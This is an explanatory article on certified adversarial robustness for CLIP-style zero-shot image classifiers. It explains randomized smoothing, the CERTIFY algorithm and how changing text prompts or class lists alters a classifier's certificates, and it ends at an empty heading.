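# Certified robustness for zero-shot classifiers whose classes are set by text prompts

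## Classifiers built from text prompts, and what a robustness certificate promises

A zero-shot image classifier sorts images into classes that its user has described in words, without any training on labelled images of those classes. The best-known models of this kind belong to the CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) family, which OpenAI released in 2021. Like other neural networks, they are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to change the model's answer. Research on certified robustness tries to prove, for a given image, that no perturbation below a stated size can change the answer. Such a proof holds for only one classifier, and giving CLIP a new list of class descriptions creates a new classifier that the old proof does not cover.

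### From captions to a classifier

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns an image into a vector of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns text into a vector of the same dimension. Scaled to unit length, these vectors are called the image embedding and the text embedding. Their inner product is the cosine of the angle between them, so it measures how closely they point in the same direction.

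Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders together on about 400 million images from the web with their captions. Training proceeds in batches of N pairs. For each batch the model computes all N × N inner products s_ij between image i and caption j. The loss for image i is

−log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ],

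where τ is a temperature that sets how sharply the loss separates high scores from low ones. This is the usual classification loss, with the N captions of the batch in the place of classes. A second term does the same for each caption against the N images, and the training objective averages the two. It rewards the encoders for placing an image close to its own caption and far from the others.

Classification needs no further training. The user writes one prompt per class, usually by putting the class name into a template such as "a photo of a ...", and the text encoder turns the K prompts into K text embeddings t_1, ..., t_K. Writing f(x) for the embedding of image x, the prediction is

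argmax over k of f(x) · t_k,

that is, the class whose prompt has the largest inner product with the image. By this rule the best CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2% on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, without any of ImageNet's labelled training images.

A small example with three coordinates shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the image embedding is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and that the prompts for cat, dog and truck have these embeddings:

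| Prompt | Text embedding | Inner product with the image |
|---|---|---|
| a photo of a cat | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.960 |
| a photo of a dog | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.168 + 0.768 = 0.936 |
| a photo of a truck | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 = 0.480 |

The classifier predicts "cat". Its margin over "dog", the difference between the two inner products, is only 0.024, while its margin over "truck" is 0.48.

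If the three text embeddings are stacked as the rows of a matrix W, the three scores are the product W f(x). This is the same operation as the last layer of an ordinary image classifier, which is a linear classifier on the features the network extracts. An ordinary classifier learns W from labelled images, whereas CLIP's text encoder produces it from the prompts. Radford and colleagues therefore describe the text encoder as a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another. *Generative Models* (2026), a survey, likewise describes the text embeddings as static classification weights.

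Writing prompts therefore means choosing the classifier's weights. If the user in the example adds a fourth prompt, "a photo of a lynx", with embedding (0.7, 0.714, 0), its score is 0.99 and the answer becomes "lynx", although neither the image nor the image encoder has changed. However, the classifier is linear only in the image embedding. An attacker changes the pixels, which a deep network maps to that embedding.

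### Small changes to the image

An adversarial perturbation δ is a small change to the pixel values of an image x that makes the classifier give x + δ a different class from x. The l2 norm measures the size of δ as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The l2 ball of radius ε around x contains every image x + δ whose δ has an l2 norm of at most ε. Most attack experiments on CLIP use the l∞ norm instead, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. A limit of 1/255 in this norm allows each value to move by up to one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

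The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how the classification loss changes with each pixel value, moves every value a little in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the allowed ball, and repeats. In the example above, pushing the image embedding from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0.5, 0.866, 0) would be enough to change the answer, because the score for "cat" falls to 0.920 and the score for "dog" rises to 0.971.

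Such attacks nearly always succeed against the original CLIP. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a mid-sized CLIP model on 14 datasets, from everyday objects to satellite images. Its average accuracy was 62.03% on clean images, 3.06% after ten steps of PGD with a limit of 1/255, and 0.05% under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks that needs no manual tuning. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, accuracy fell from 85.05% to zero. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) reports a similar drop for the original CLIP on ImageNet, from 68.1% to 0.6%.

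### Training the encoder to resist attacks

The main defence so far has been adversarial fine-tuning, which continues training the image encoder on images that an attack has perturbed. Mao and co-authors introduced the first such method for CLIP, TeCoA, in 2023. For each labelled ImageNet picture, they computed a perturbation that raised the loss against the class prompts, then adjusted the image encoder so that the perturbed picture again scored highest with the correct prompt. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review of these defences, identifies the new element as the training objective, which keeps perturbed images aligned with their texts. Ordinary adversarial training had broken that alignment, and with it the ability to classify by prompt. TeCoA originally used only two attack steps per image and limited perturbations to just 1/255. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that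 later work got better results with ten attack steps and fewer passes over the data.

In *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2024) observed that after TeCoA fine-tuning on ImageNet, accuracy on other tasks often drops, and the robustness does not carry over to images very different from those in ImageNet, such as satellite images.

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann et al., 2024) proposed FARE, which uses neither labels nor prompts. The attack step searches for the perturbation that moves the image embedding furthest from its clean position, and the training step pulls the embedding back towards where the original CLIP had put it. Since no prompt enters the objective, the encoder does not specialise in one list of classes. The paper reports clean accuracy close to that of the original model, but somewhat lower robustness than TeCoA. It also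 covers larger models trained at perturbation limits of 2/255 and 4/255, where the weaker recipe was of little use.

Later methods mostly add terms to these two. PMG-AFT penalises departures from the original CLIP's predictions, and TGA-ZSR guides the encoder's attention to image regions that match the text. AdvFLYP, by Xing and colleagues, replaces the labelled pictures with a million captioned images from the web and returns to CLIP's own contrastive loss. Xing and colleagues also retrained the earlier defences on ImageNet and tested all of them in the same way. The table gives their averages over 14 datasets, in per cent, with a limit of 1/255.

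| Model | Clean images | PGD, ten steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03 | 3.06 | 0.05 |
| TeCoA | 51.35 | 33.77 | 32.17 |
| FARE | 59.45 | 21.92 | 20.97 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25 | 35.85 | 33.89 |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.28 | 37.93 | 0.07 |
| AdvFLYP, full version | 55.84 | 39.15 | 37.74 |

Methods since TeCoA have made modest progress, gaining about five and a half points of accuracy under AutoAttack and recovering some clean accuracy. When Xing and colleagues tested four methods at 4/255, a change that is still hard to see, none kept more than about 4% accuracy under AutoAttack. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports a mean gain of 6.4% over FARE in accuracy under attack. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) uses the text encoder's responses as a guide to limit how far fine-tuning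 can move an image's representation.

A second family of defences leaves the encoder unchanged and repairs the image or the embedding when a request comes in. Some of the reported figures are much higher. *Backdoor as Probe* reports 60.7% accuracy on ImageNet under attack for its own method and 60.0% for a competitor, R-TPT. How to interpret these figures depends on whether the attacker took the repair step into account. The defence in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) adds a counter-perturbation to each incoming image, and its main results assume an attacker who does not know this. The paper also derives an attack that accounts for the counter-perturbation. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) concludes that existing defences of this type remain vulnerable to attacks designed for them, though *ATAC* (2025) claims some robustness even against such attacks, which it says require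 considerable computation.

### Why surviving an attack is not a proof

*Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced TGA-ZSR and reported a gain of 23.84% over FARE in accuracy under attack. In tests by Xing and colleagues, TGA-ZSR was the best of the earlier defences under PGD but did no better than an undefended model under AutoAttack. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 28.89% for TGA-ZSR under AutoAttack at the same limit. The last two groups trained it on different data, one on ImageNet and the other on a smaller subset, and their test sets overlap only in part. This may explain some of the very large difference between their AutoAttack results, but the full cause cannot be determined from the published figures.

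An attack can prove that a harmful perturbation exists by finding one, but a failed attack does not rule one out. Checking every candidate is impossible because a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and allowing each just three settings (one step down, unchanged, one step up) already gives 3 to the power of 150,528 images.

Choi and colleagues define the quantity of interest as the minimum l2 distance from a correctly classified image x to an image that the classifier gets wrong. Every successful attack gives an upper bound on this distance, and a better attack can always lower that bound. They note that many earlier robustness claims were overturned because the minimum is hard to measure accurately. Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) make the same complaint in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*. They mention, as one common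 cause, that a defence may only garble the gradients the attacker follows, so the search fails even though the harmful perturbation still exists.

The choice of perturbation in training also matters. Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) point out in *PDA* that adversarial training often relies on one type of perturbation, such as l∞, and may leave the model exposed to others. The prompt used to build the training attacks matters too, because images built against one wording may not work against another. Zhang and colleagues built adversarial images for six animal classes against the template "A photo of a ...". All of the images lowered the similarity to that prompt, but only 64.8% lowered the similarity to fuller descriptions of the animal written by a language model.

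### Certificates, radii and certified accuracy

A certificate is a proof that the predicted class stays the same for every perturbation in a stated set. When the set is an l2 ball, its radius R is called the certified radius and is a lower bound on the minimum distance. The classifier gives x + δ the same class as x for every δ with an l2 norm below R. The proof does not depend on how an attacker finds δ, so the guarantee covers PGD, AutoAttack and any future attack. Some certificates are statistical, with a small, stated chance of error. These include certificates from randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image. Most certificates for CLIP use this method.

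A certificate guarantees that the classifier's prediction stays the same for every image within the certified radius, but not that the prediction is correct. If the classifier labels a cat as a dog, a certificate with a large radius proves that it will also label every nearby image as a dog. Researchers therefore judge a classifier as a whole by its certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test images for which the prediction is correct and the certified radius is at least r.

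A certification procedure may also abstain, returning neither a class nor a radius, if the evidence is too weak. An abstention lowers certified accuracy just as an error does.

In a hypothetical test set of five images, three are classified correctly, with certified radii of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The fourth is misclassified with a radius of 1.2, and the procedure abstains on the fifth. Only correct answers count toward certified accuracy, whatever the radius of the wrong one, so it is 60% at radius 0, 40% at radius 0.5 and zero at radius 1.

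As Choi and colleagues note, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the accuracy a classifier would keep under any attack of that size. The true value lies between this bound and the accuracy measured under the best attack so far. The gap can be wide because a proof method may fail to certify an image that is safe. Nirala and colleagues observe that smoothing usually certifies smaller radii than empirical defences appear to withstand.

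Comparing the two kinds of figure also requires care with the norms. A perturbation that changes all 150,528 values by 1/255 has an l2 norm of about 1.52 (√150,528 / 255), so an l2 certificate on that scale covers every 1/255 attack only if its radius exceeds 1.52. A radius of 0.5 covers many perturbations, including some that change a few pixels strongly, but not all of those in the table above.

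### A certificate for a classifier that did not exist yesterday

Let F_T denote the classifier that a prompt set T defines. A certificate with radius R guarantees that F_T(x + δ) = F_T(x) for every δ with an l2 norm below R. Changing the prompt set defines a different classifier, which the old proof does not cover. In the cat example, a certificate for the three-class classifier might have guaranteed the answer "cat" within some radius, but once the user adds "lynx", the answer changes even on the unperturbed image.

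The provider of an ordinary classifier can measure its certified robustness before release because the classes are fixed. The provider computes radii on a test set, publishes the certified accuracy, and runs the same procedure on new images as they arrive. CLIP's provider can't follow this order. Nirala and colleagues describe the full classifier as unknown during training, because it exists only once a user writes the prompts. A user who wants to distinguish six kinds of roof damage can infer little from a certified accuracy published for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and one template.

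The user can rerun the certification for the new prompts. With randomized smoothing, this means passing up to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies of each image through the encoder every time the wording or the list of classes changes. The image encoder does most of this computation, but its output for a given noisy copy does not depend on the prompts.

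## Certifying CLIP by randomized smoothing with the prompts held fixed

Once a user has fixed the prompts, CLIP is an ordinary classifier, so general certification methods apply to it. Randomized smoothing is the one that scales to networks of CLIP's size. Lecuyer et al. and then Li et al. proved the first guarantees for it. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a stronger guarantee that cannot be improved without knowing more about the classifier. Nirala et al. applied Cohen et al.'s algorithm to CLIP.

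### A vote over noisy copies

Let f be the base classifier, here CLIP with a fixed prompt set. The smoothed classifier g answers with the class that f gives most often when random noise disturbs the image:

g(x) = argmax over c of P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise ε shifts each pixel value independently by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ, the noise level. In the earlier cat example, each noisy copy counts as one vote for its highest-scoring prompt, regardless of the margin. A copy whose "cat" score is only slightly higher than its "dog" score still counts as one vote for "cat".

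The certificate applies to g, not f, so running CLIP once on the clean image gives an answer with no guarantee. A user who wants the guarantee has to classify the image by a vote over noisy copies, which takes much less computation than certifying. With 100 noisy copies per image, the ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds per answer, classified 65% of images correctly and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it classified 69% correctly and abstained on 1%.

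An attacker can still make the procedure abstain inside the certified radius. A perturbation may push the leading class down to just over half the votes, with a single rival just under half. The true majority is unchanged, but a vote over a limited number of noisy copies often can't establish it.

### Why a clear majority implies a radius

Write p_A for the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class and p_B for the probability of the runner-up. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645. The theorem states that g(x + δ) = g(x) for every perturbation δ with an l2 norm below

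R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

It assumes nothing about f, which may be a network of any size and design.

To see why it holds, think of the noisy copies as a cloud of points centred on x. Perturbing the image by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and most of the votes stay where they were. It remains to find the largest number of votes that the move could cost the winner. At a point z, the density of the new cloud divided by the density of the old one is

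exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ),

which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. Points on the far side from δ become less likely and points on the near side become more likely. The worst possible f therefore puts its whole "cat" region on the losing side, behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. (The formal step is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of statistical tests.) Measured along δ, the cloud is a one-dimensional normal distribution, so a region that held a share p_A of the old cloud holds

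Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of the new one. By the same argument a rival can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). "Cat" keeps its lead as long as the first quantity exceeds the second, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives R.

With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05, a perturbation of norm 0.2 leaves "cat" with at least Φ(1.645 − 0.8) ≈ 80% of the votes. The guaranteed share falls to one half at a norm of 0.411, which is the certified radius.

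R is the largest radius that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone, because the flat-boundary classifier in the proof has the same p_A and p_B and changes its answer just beyond R. A particular network's true robust radius may be far larger. For example, Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier whose vote has the same winner everywhere but whose certified radius at one point is arbitrarily small.

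### The CERTIFY algorithm

The CERTIFY algorithm estimates p_A by sampling, because p_A cannot be computed exactly for a deep network. It takes an image, a noise level σ, two sample sizes n₀ and n, and an error probability α. The usual settings are n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001.

1. Classify n₀ noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify n fresh noisy copies and count the votes k for the candidate.
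3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p_A. This is the probability p at which k or more votes out of n would occur with a chance of exactly α. If the true p_A were any lower, so good a result would be rarer still.
4. If the lower bound exceeds one half, return the candidate and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

The formula in the last step follows from the theorem if we set the runner-up's probability to 1 − p, the highest total probability the other classes can have.

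If σ = 0.25, α = 0.001, and "cat" gets 95,000 of 100,000 votes, the observed share is 0.95 and the lower bound on p_A is 0.9478. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9478) is about 1.624, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.624 = 0.406. Allowing for sampling error reduces the radius by only 0.005 from what it would be if p_A were known to be 0.95. With 80,000 votes the radius would be 0.21, and with 99,000 it would be 0.57.

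The two batches of copies must be separate. Using the same votes to pick the candidate and estimate its share would overestimate the share of a class that led by luck, and the lower bound would no longer hold with the stated confidence.

CERTIFY treats all other classes as one, which is simple but can make it abstain when the full theorem would give a certificate. If 45% of the votes go to one class, 20% to the next and the rest to many others, the full theorem with σ = 0.25 would give a radius of about 0.09, but CERTIFY abstains because no class has half the votes. Cohen and colleagues found this pattern uncommon in their experiments, where most of the votes outside the top class went to a single runner-up. A prompt set with many closely related classes could spread the votes more widely.

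The error probability α applies to each certificate separately, so a test set of 500 images with α = 0.001 will have at most 0.5 wrong certificates on average. The published figures are therefore, strictly speaking, "approximate" certified accuracies. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for whole test sets and find that it makes a negligible difference when α is small.

### The ceiling on certified radii

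In the best case every copy votes for the same class. Even then, n votes cannot show that p_A equals 1. The lower bound is α^(1/n), because a class with that probability would win all n votes with a chance of exactly α. No certificate can therefore exceed

R_max = σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the lower bound is 0.99993 and the ceiling is about 3.81σ. At σ = 0.25, the ceiling is about 0.95, regardless of the image or how good the classifier is. The table gives the ceiling for other sample sizes at the same α.

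| Noisy copies per image | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Taking more samples soon stops being worthwhile. The last row uses ten times as many samples as the row above it, but its maximum certifiable radius is only a seventh larger. Increasing σ raises the maximum radius in proportion, but the classifier then has to recognise noisier images.

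Because the radius grows slowly with the number of samples, using fewer samples reduces it only modestly in many cases. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) derive scaling laws for radius and accuracy in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* and conclude that a hundred to a thousand times fewer samples can suffice with minimal loss. The worked example partly supports this. With 950 votes out of 1,000 instead of 95,000 out of 100,000, the lower bound falls to about 0.925 and the radius from 0.41 to 0.36. The loss is greater for the easiest images, whose radii fall from near 3.81σ to at most 2.46σ.

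### Why other verifiers do not reach CLIP's encoders

Smoothing treats the network as a black box and only counts its predictions. The alternatives analyse the network's internal computation, which becomes impractical as the network grows.

Exact verifiers determine whether any perturbation within a given radius changes the answer, usually by encoding the network as a logical or integer-programming problem. A ReLU unit outputs either zero or its input, and each unit that could do either can double the number of cases to check. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reported that no exact method had verified networks with more than about 100,000 activations, and that networks of that size could be verified only if they were trained in a way that limited what they could learn. ViT-B/32, the smallest vision transformer in the CLIP family, has 12 layers with 3,072 hidden units for each of 50 positions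 (49 image patches and a summary token), which makes more than 1.8 million activations without counting the attention layers.

Bound-propagation verifiers trade precision for speed. They start with the range of each pixel value and compute, layer by layer, a region guaranteed to contain every activation a perturbed image could produce. These regions are too large because the method discards information about how activations depend on each other. If a and b are both copies of a number between 0 and 1, then a − b is always 0, but the two ranges alone only place it between −1 and 1. This excess grows over many layers until the final ranges for the classes overlap and the method can certify nothing. As of 2019, according to Cohen and colleagues, no method of this kind was feasible on networks able to classify ImageNet, and all of them required a specific architecture or extensive adaptation to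 a new one. In their 2023 work on CLIP, Nirala and colleagues still described non-smoothing verifiers as unfeasible for larger networks. Another approach uses Lipschitz bounds, which limit how far the embedding can move relative to the image, but these tend to be very loose for ordinary expressive networks.

Randomized smoothing is slow because the encoder must process many noisy copies of each image. Nirala and colleagues took about 67 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies, using CLIP's RN50 encoder on a consumer graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti. At that rate, certifying 500 images for one prompt set and one noise level takes more than nine hours.

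### What a classifier needs under noise

Choi and colleagues note that the certified radius depends essentially on the base classifier's accuracy on noisy images. In an image with 150,528 values, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical l2 norm of σ√150,528, or about 97, while the radius in the worked example was 0.406. The classifier therefore has to recognise images about 240 times as far from the original as the largest perturbation certified in that example.

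A network trained only on clean images can't be expected to classify noisy ones correctly. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on images with added Gaussian noise, using the same σ as in certification. The table shows the certified accuracy, in per cent, that a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, achieved on 500 ImageNet images after this training.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
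|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |

The zeros occur at radii above the sampling ceiling, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.91 for σ = 0.50. More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy at small ones, so the best σ depends on the radius the user needs.

### Certified accuracy of unmodified CLIP

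Nirala and colleagues ran CERTIFY on the original CLIP without retraining it. They tested two encoders, the convolutional RN50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, along with a ViT-B-32 model from OpenCLIP, an independent project that trains CLIP-style models on the public LAION dataset. The test images were every hundredth image of ImageNet and every twentieth of CIFAR-10, about 500 of each. The prompts came from the templates OpenAI published with CLIP, 80 for ImageNet and 18 for CIFAR-10. Each classifier used one template, because averaging the embeddings of many templates, as OpenAI usually does, would have defeated the purpose of testing new wordings.

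The results are curves of certified accuracy against radius, and they show the same trends across models and datasets. Certified accuracy drops considerably as σ rises. Nirala and colleagues expected this because CLIP was trained on clean images and they did not change its weights. ViT-B/32 was both more accurate and more robust than RN50. CLIP did slightly better than OpenCLIP, but the difference may be chance, since an accuracy near 50% measured on 500 images has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points.

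Because noise lowers accuracy, adding more of it does not always increase the certified radius. Suppose CLIP classifies a noisy copy of an image correctly with probability 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 0.75 at σ = 0.5. Ignoring sampling error, the certified radius falls from 0.41 to 0.5 × 0.674 = 0.34. The same increase in noise would have enlarged the radius for a base classifier that tolerates noise well, which is why later methods remove the noise before the image reaches CLIP or adapt the prompts to noisy images.

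Nirala and colleagues also compared CLIP with a ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10. The two had similar accuracy on clean images, but CLIP was less robust. If the ResNet was trained on noisy images, as Cohen and colleagues' networks were, some of the gap comes from that training rather than from the difference between prompts and a learned last layer. The two sets of radii were also in different units, which favoured CLIP.

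### From the transformed image back to the original pixels

Before a picture reaches CLIP's image encoder, a fixed preprocessing step resizes it to 224 × 224 pixels and normalises it by subtracting an average from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation. Nirala and colleagues add the smoothing noise after this step, so their radii measure changes to the transformed image rather than to the original file, which is what an attacker usually changes.

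Apart from the rounding of pixel values, the preprocessing has the form T(x) = Ax + b, where the matrix A resizes and divides, and b accounts for the subtracted averages. A change δ to the original pixels gives

T(x + δ) − T(x) = Aδ.

The averages cancel. A certificate with radius R in the transformed space covers δ whenever ‖Aδ‖ < R. The norm of the matrix, ‖A‖, is the largest factor by which A can lengthen any vector, so ‖Aδ‖ is at most ‖A‖ ‖δ‖. The answer is therefore constant for every δ with

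‖δ‖ < R / ‖A‖,

and R/‖A‖ is a certified radius in original pixels.

Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image from 32 × 32 pixels to 224 × 224 makes each side seven times as long. The simplest method turns each original pixel into a block of 7 × 7 identical pixels. Changing one original value by d then changes 49 values by d, so the l2 norm of the change is √49 × d = 7d. Since the blocks do not overlap, the l2 norm of every perturbation grows by exactly a factor of 7. Smoother interpolation gives nearly the same result. Its largest growth factor is at least 7, because brightening the whole image evenly still multiplies the perturbation's norm by 7.

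Normalisation adds a second factor. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, CLIP's published preprocessing divides the colour channels by numbers between 0.26 and 0.28. Dividing by the smallest of these stretches a change the most, by 1/0.26 or about 3.8. Together the two steps give ‖A‖ = 7/0.26, or about 27. The radius of 0.406 from the worked example therefore shrinks to 0.015 in the original CIFAR-10 pixels. This covers changing a single colour value by three steps out of 255, but not by four.

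The same certificate gives different radii for other image sizes:

| Original image | Factor ‖A‖ | Radius in original pixels (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32, enlarged | 26.9 | 0.015 |
| 224 × 224, not resized | 3.8 | 0.106 |
| 448 × 448, each 2 × 2 block averaged | 1.9 | 0.211 |

The last row agrees with a result by Cohen and colleagues, who show that a smoothed classifier for small images can be turned into one for images twice as wide and twice as high, with double the certified radius. The new classifier first averages each 2 × 2 block, which halves the standard deviation of the noise, so the noise added to the larger image can be twice as large. When a small image is enlarged, the noise acts separately on 49 copies of each original pixel, and a network can average much of it away. The larger radius in the enlarged image therefore gives no extra protection to the original.

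These conversions limit what the transformed-space certificates can prove. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of 0.217, and covering every change of that norm would take a transformed radius of about 5.9. Even with σ = 1.00 and a unanimous vote, 100,000 samples certify a radius of at most 3.81, so smoothing at these settings cannot cover every l∞ attack with a limit of 1/255.

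One can also certify in the original space by adding the noise before preprocessing. Nirala and colleagues tried this for RN50 on ImageNet and found that CLIP's certified robustness was very limited, probably because normalisation amplifies the noise. For an image already at 224 × 224, noise of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale becomes noise of about 0.96 after normalisation. The lowest noise level Cohen and colleagues used on ImageNet is therefore about as hard for CLIP's encoder as the highest level in the transformed-space experiments, at which CLIP had already lost much of its accuracy.

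### Comparing radii between papers

A radius of 0.5 can therefore mean very different guarantees. Cohen and colleagues measure it in brightness on the 0–1 scale. To match that guarantee on a 224 × 224 image, CLIP would need a radius of about 1.9 on the transformed image, which is roughly the largest that can be certified at σ = 0.50. The problem is worse in the comparison with ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10, because the ResNet's radii are measured in image space and CLIP's on the enlarged, normalised image. In common units, CLIP's disadvantage would be larger than it appears in the published curves.

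*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) also samples differently, using 10,000 noisy copies per image for CLIP's larger ViT-L/14 encoder and two other models. For a CERTIFY-style vote at α = 0.001, that number would lower the largest certifiable radius from 3.81σ to 3.20σ. Some of the paper's reported radii also apply to the stability of the image embedding, not of the predicted class. Two certified accuracies can be compared fairly only if they use the same image space, pixel scale and certified property, and, for zero-shot classifiers, the same prompt set.

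## How changing the prompts changes the classifier and its certificate

A user can reword the template around the class names, add or remove a class, or replace the whole list of classes. Removing a class other than the predicted one leaves most certificates valid, but adding a class can invalidate any of them. Whether a certificate still holds after the template is reworded depends on how far the text embeddings move relative to one another.

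### The boundary between two classes

Write z for the embedding of an image and u_c for the text embedding of class c. The classifier prefers c to a rival c′ when z · u_c is larger than z · u_c′, so the boundary between the two classes consists of the points z where

z · (u_c − u_c′) = 0.

The boundary between two classes is a flat surface through the origin, perpendicular to the difference between their text embeddings. Since all embeddings have unit length, the squared distance between z and u_c is 2 − 2 z · u_c, so the prompt with the largest inner product is also the nearest. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, describe the classes as Voronoi cells. Each cell contains the points on the unit sphere that are closer to one text embedding than to any other.

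In the earlier example with cat, dog and truck, the image and the prompts for "cat" and "dog" lie in one plane, with "cat" at 36.9°, the image at 53.1° and "dog" at 73.7°. The boundary is halfway between the two prompts, at 55.3°, so the image is only 2.2° inside the cat region.

A new template moves every text embedding and so tilts the boundaries between classes. Suppose it rotates the cat embedding 5° away from the image embedding and leaves the dog embedding unchanged. The boundary moves to 52.8° and the prediction becomes "dog", even though the old and new cat embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.996.

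Adding a class cuts a new region out of the old ones without moving the boundaries between the old classes. The prompt for "lynx" lies at 45.6°, and the classifier now predicts "lynx" everywhere between 41.2° and 59.7°. The boundary between "cat" and "dog" is still at 55.3°, but it lies inside the lynx region and no longer affects the prediction. Removing "lynx" restores the old regions exactly.

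Replacing the whole list of prompts discards all the old decision boundaries. A vote for "cat" under the old list, for example, matches no class in a new list of six kinds of roof damage.

### Adding and removing classes

Adding a class does not change the scores of the existing classes. Under randomized smoothing, each noisy copy of the input therefore either keeps its label or switches to the new class. The original top class's share of the copies, p_A, can fall but not rise.

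In the earlier example, "cat" had 95,000 of 100,000 votes and a certified radius of 0.406. If "lynx" takes 30,000 of the votes for "cat", "cat" keeps 65,000 and the radius shrinks to 0.093. If "lynx" takes 60,000, the prediction changes to "lynx". The old certificate is the same in both cases, so the user cannot tell from it which one applies.

A weaker guarantee still holds. Every vote that "cat" loses goes to a new class, so "cat" and the new classes together keep at least 95,000 votes. If a user accepts them as one answer, such as "some kind of cat", the old radius applies to that answer.

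Removing a class other than "cat" cannot lower the share of votes for "cat". A noisy copy that voted for "cat" scored it above every other class, so it still votes for "cat" when one of the others is removed, and some copies that voted for the removed class may switch to "cat". A certificate from the CERTIFY algorithm needs only a lower bound on p_A above one half, so it holds for every shorter list that still includes "cat". A list of 1,000 classes contains 2^999 lists that include "cat", and one certificate covers them all with its original confidence. A shorter list may have a larger certified radius, but finding it requires a new count of the votes.

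A certified radius that also relies on the runner-up's share can fail to carry over when classes are removed. In the earlier example, the winner had 45% of the votes and the runner-up had 20%, and only the full smoothing theorem could certify the result. Removing all the other classes could give their votes to the runner-up, which would then win with 55%. An unsmoothed classifier does not have this problem because it does not use votes. If "cat" has the highest score at every point of the ball, it still does after any other class is removed.

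A provider could therefore certify an image once against a very long list and let users pick shorter ones. The drawback is that the extra names take votes from the winning class. In *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of added names on ordinary accuracy, without smoothing. They used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five. CLIP's ViT-B/32 model classified 81.2% of insect pictures correctly when choosing among the five insect classes. When the other 95 class names were added, its accuracy on the same pictures fell to 57.0%. By the argument above, every picture it newly got wrong was assigned to one of the added names.

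The loss depends heavily on which classes compete. Averaged over the stages of a gradual expansion of the class set, accuracy fell by 21.1 points for medium-sized mammals and 0.5 points for flowers. The same model lost about three points on two groupings of ImageNet classes. Ren and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to competition between text embeddings that are too close together, rather than to a failure to match images with the right text.

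They also searched for harmful class names to add and found that adding three was enough to cause a severe drop on the CIFAR datasets. A certificate against image perturbations doesn't protect against this attack, because the attacker changes the class list and leaves the image alone.

### Replacing the whole list

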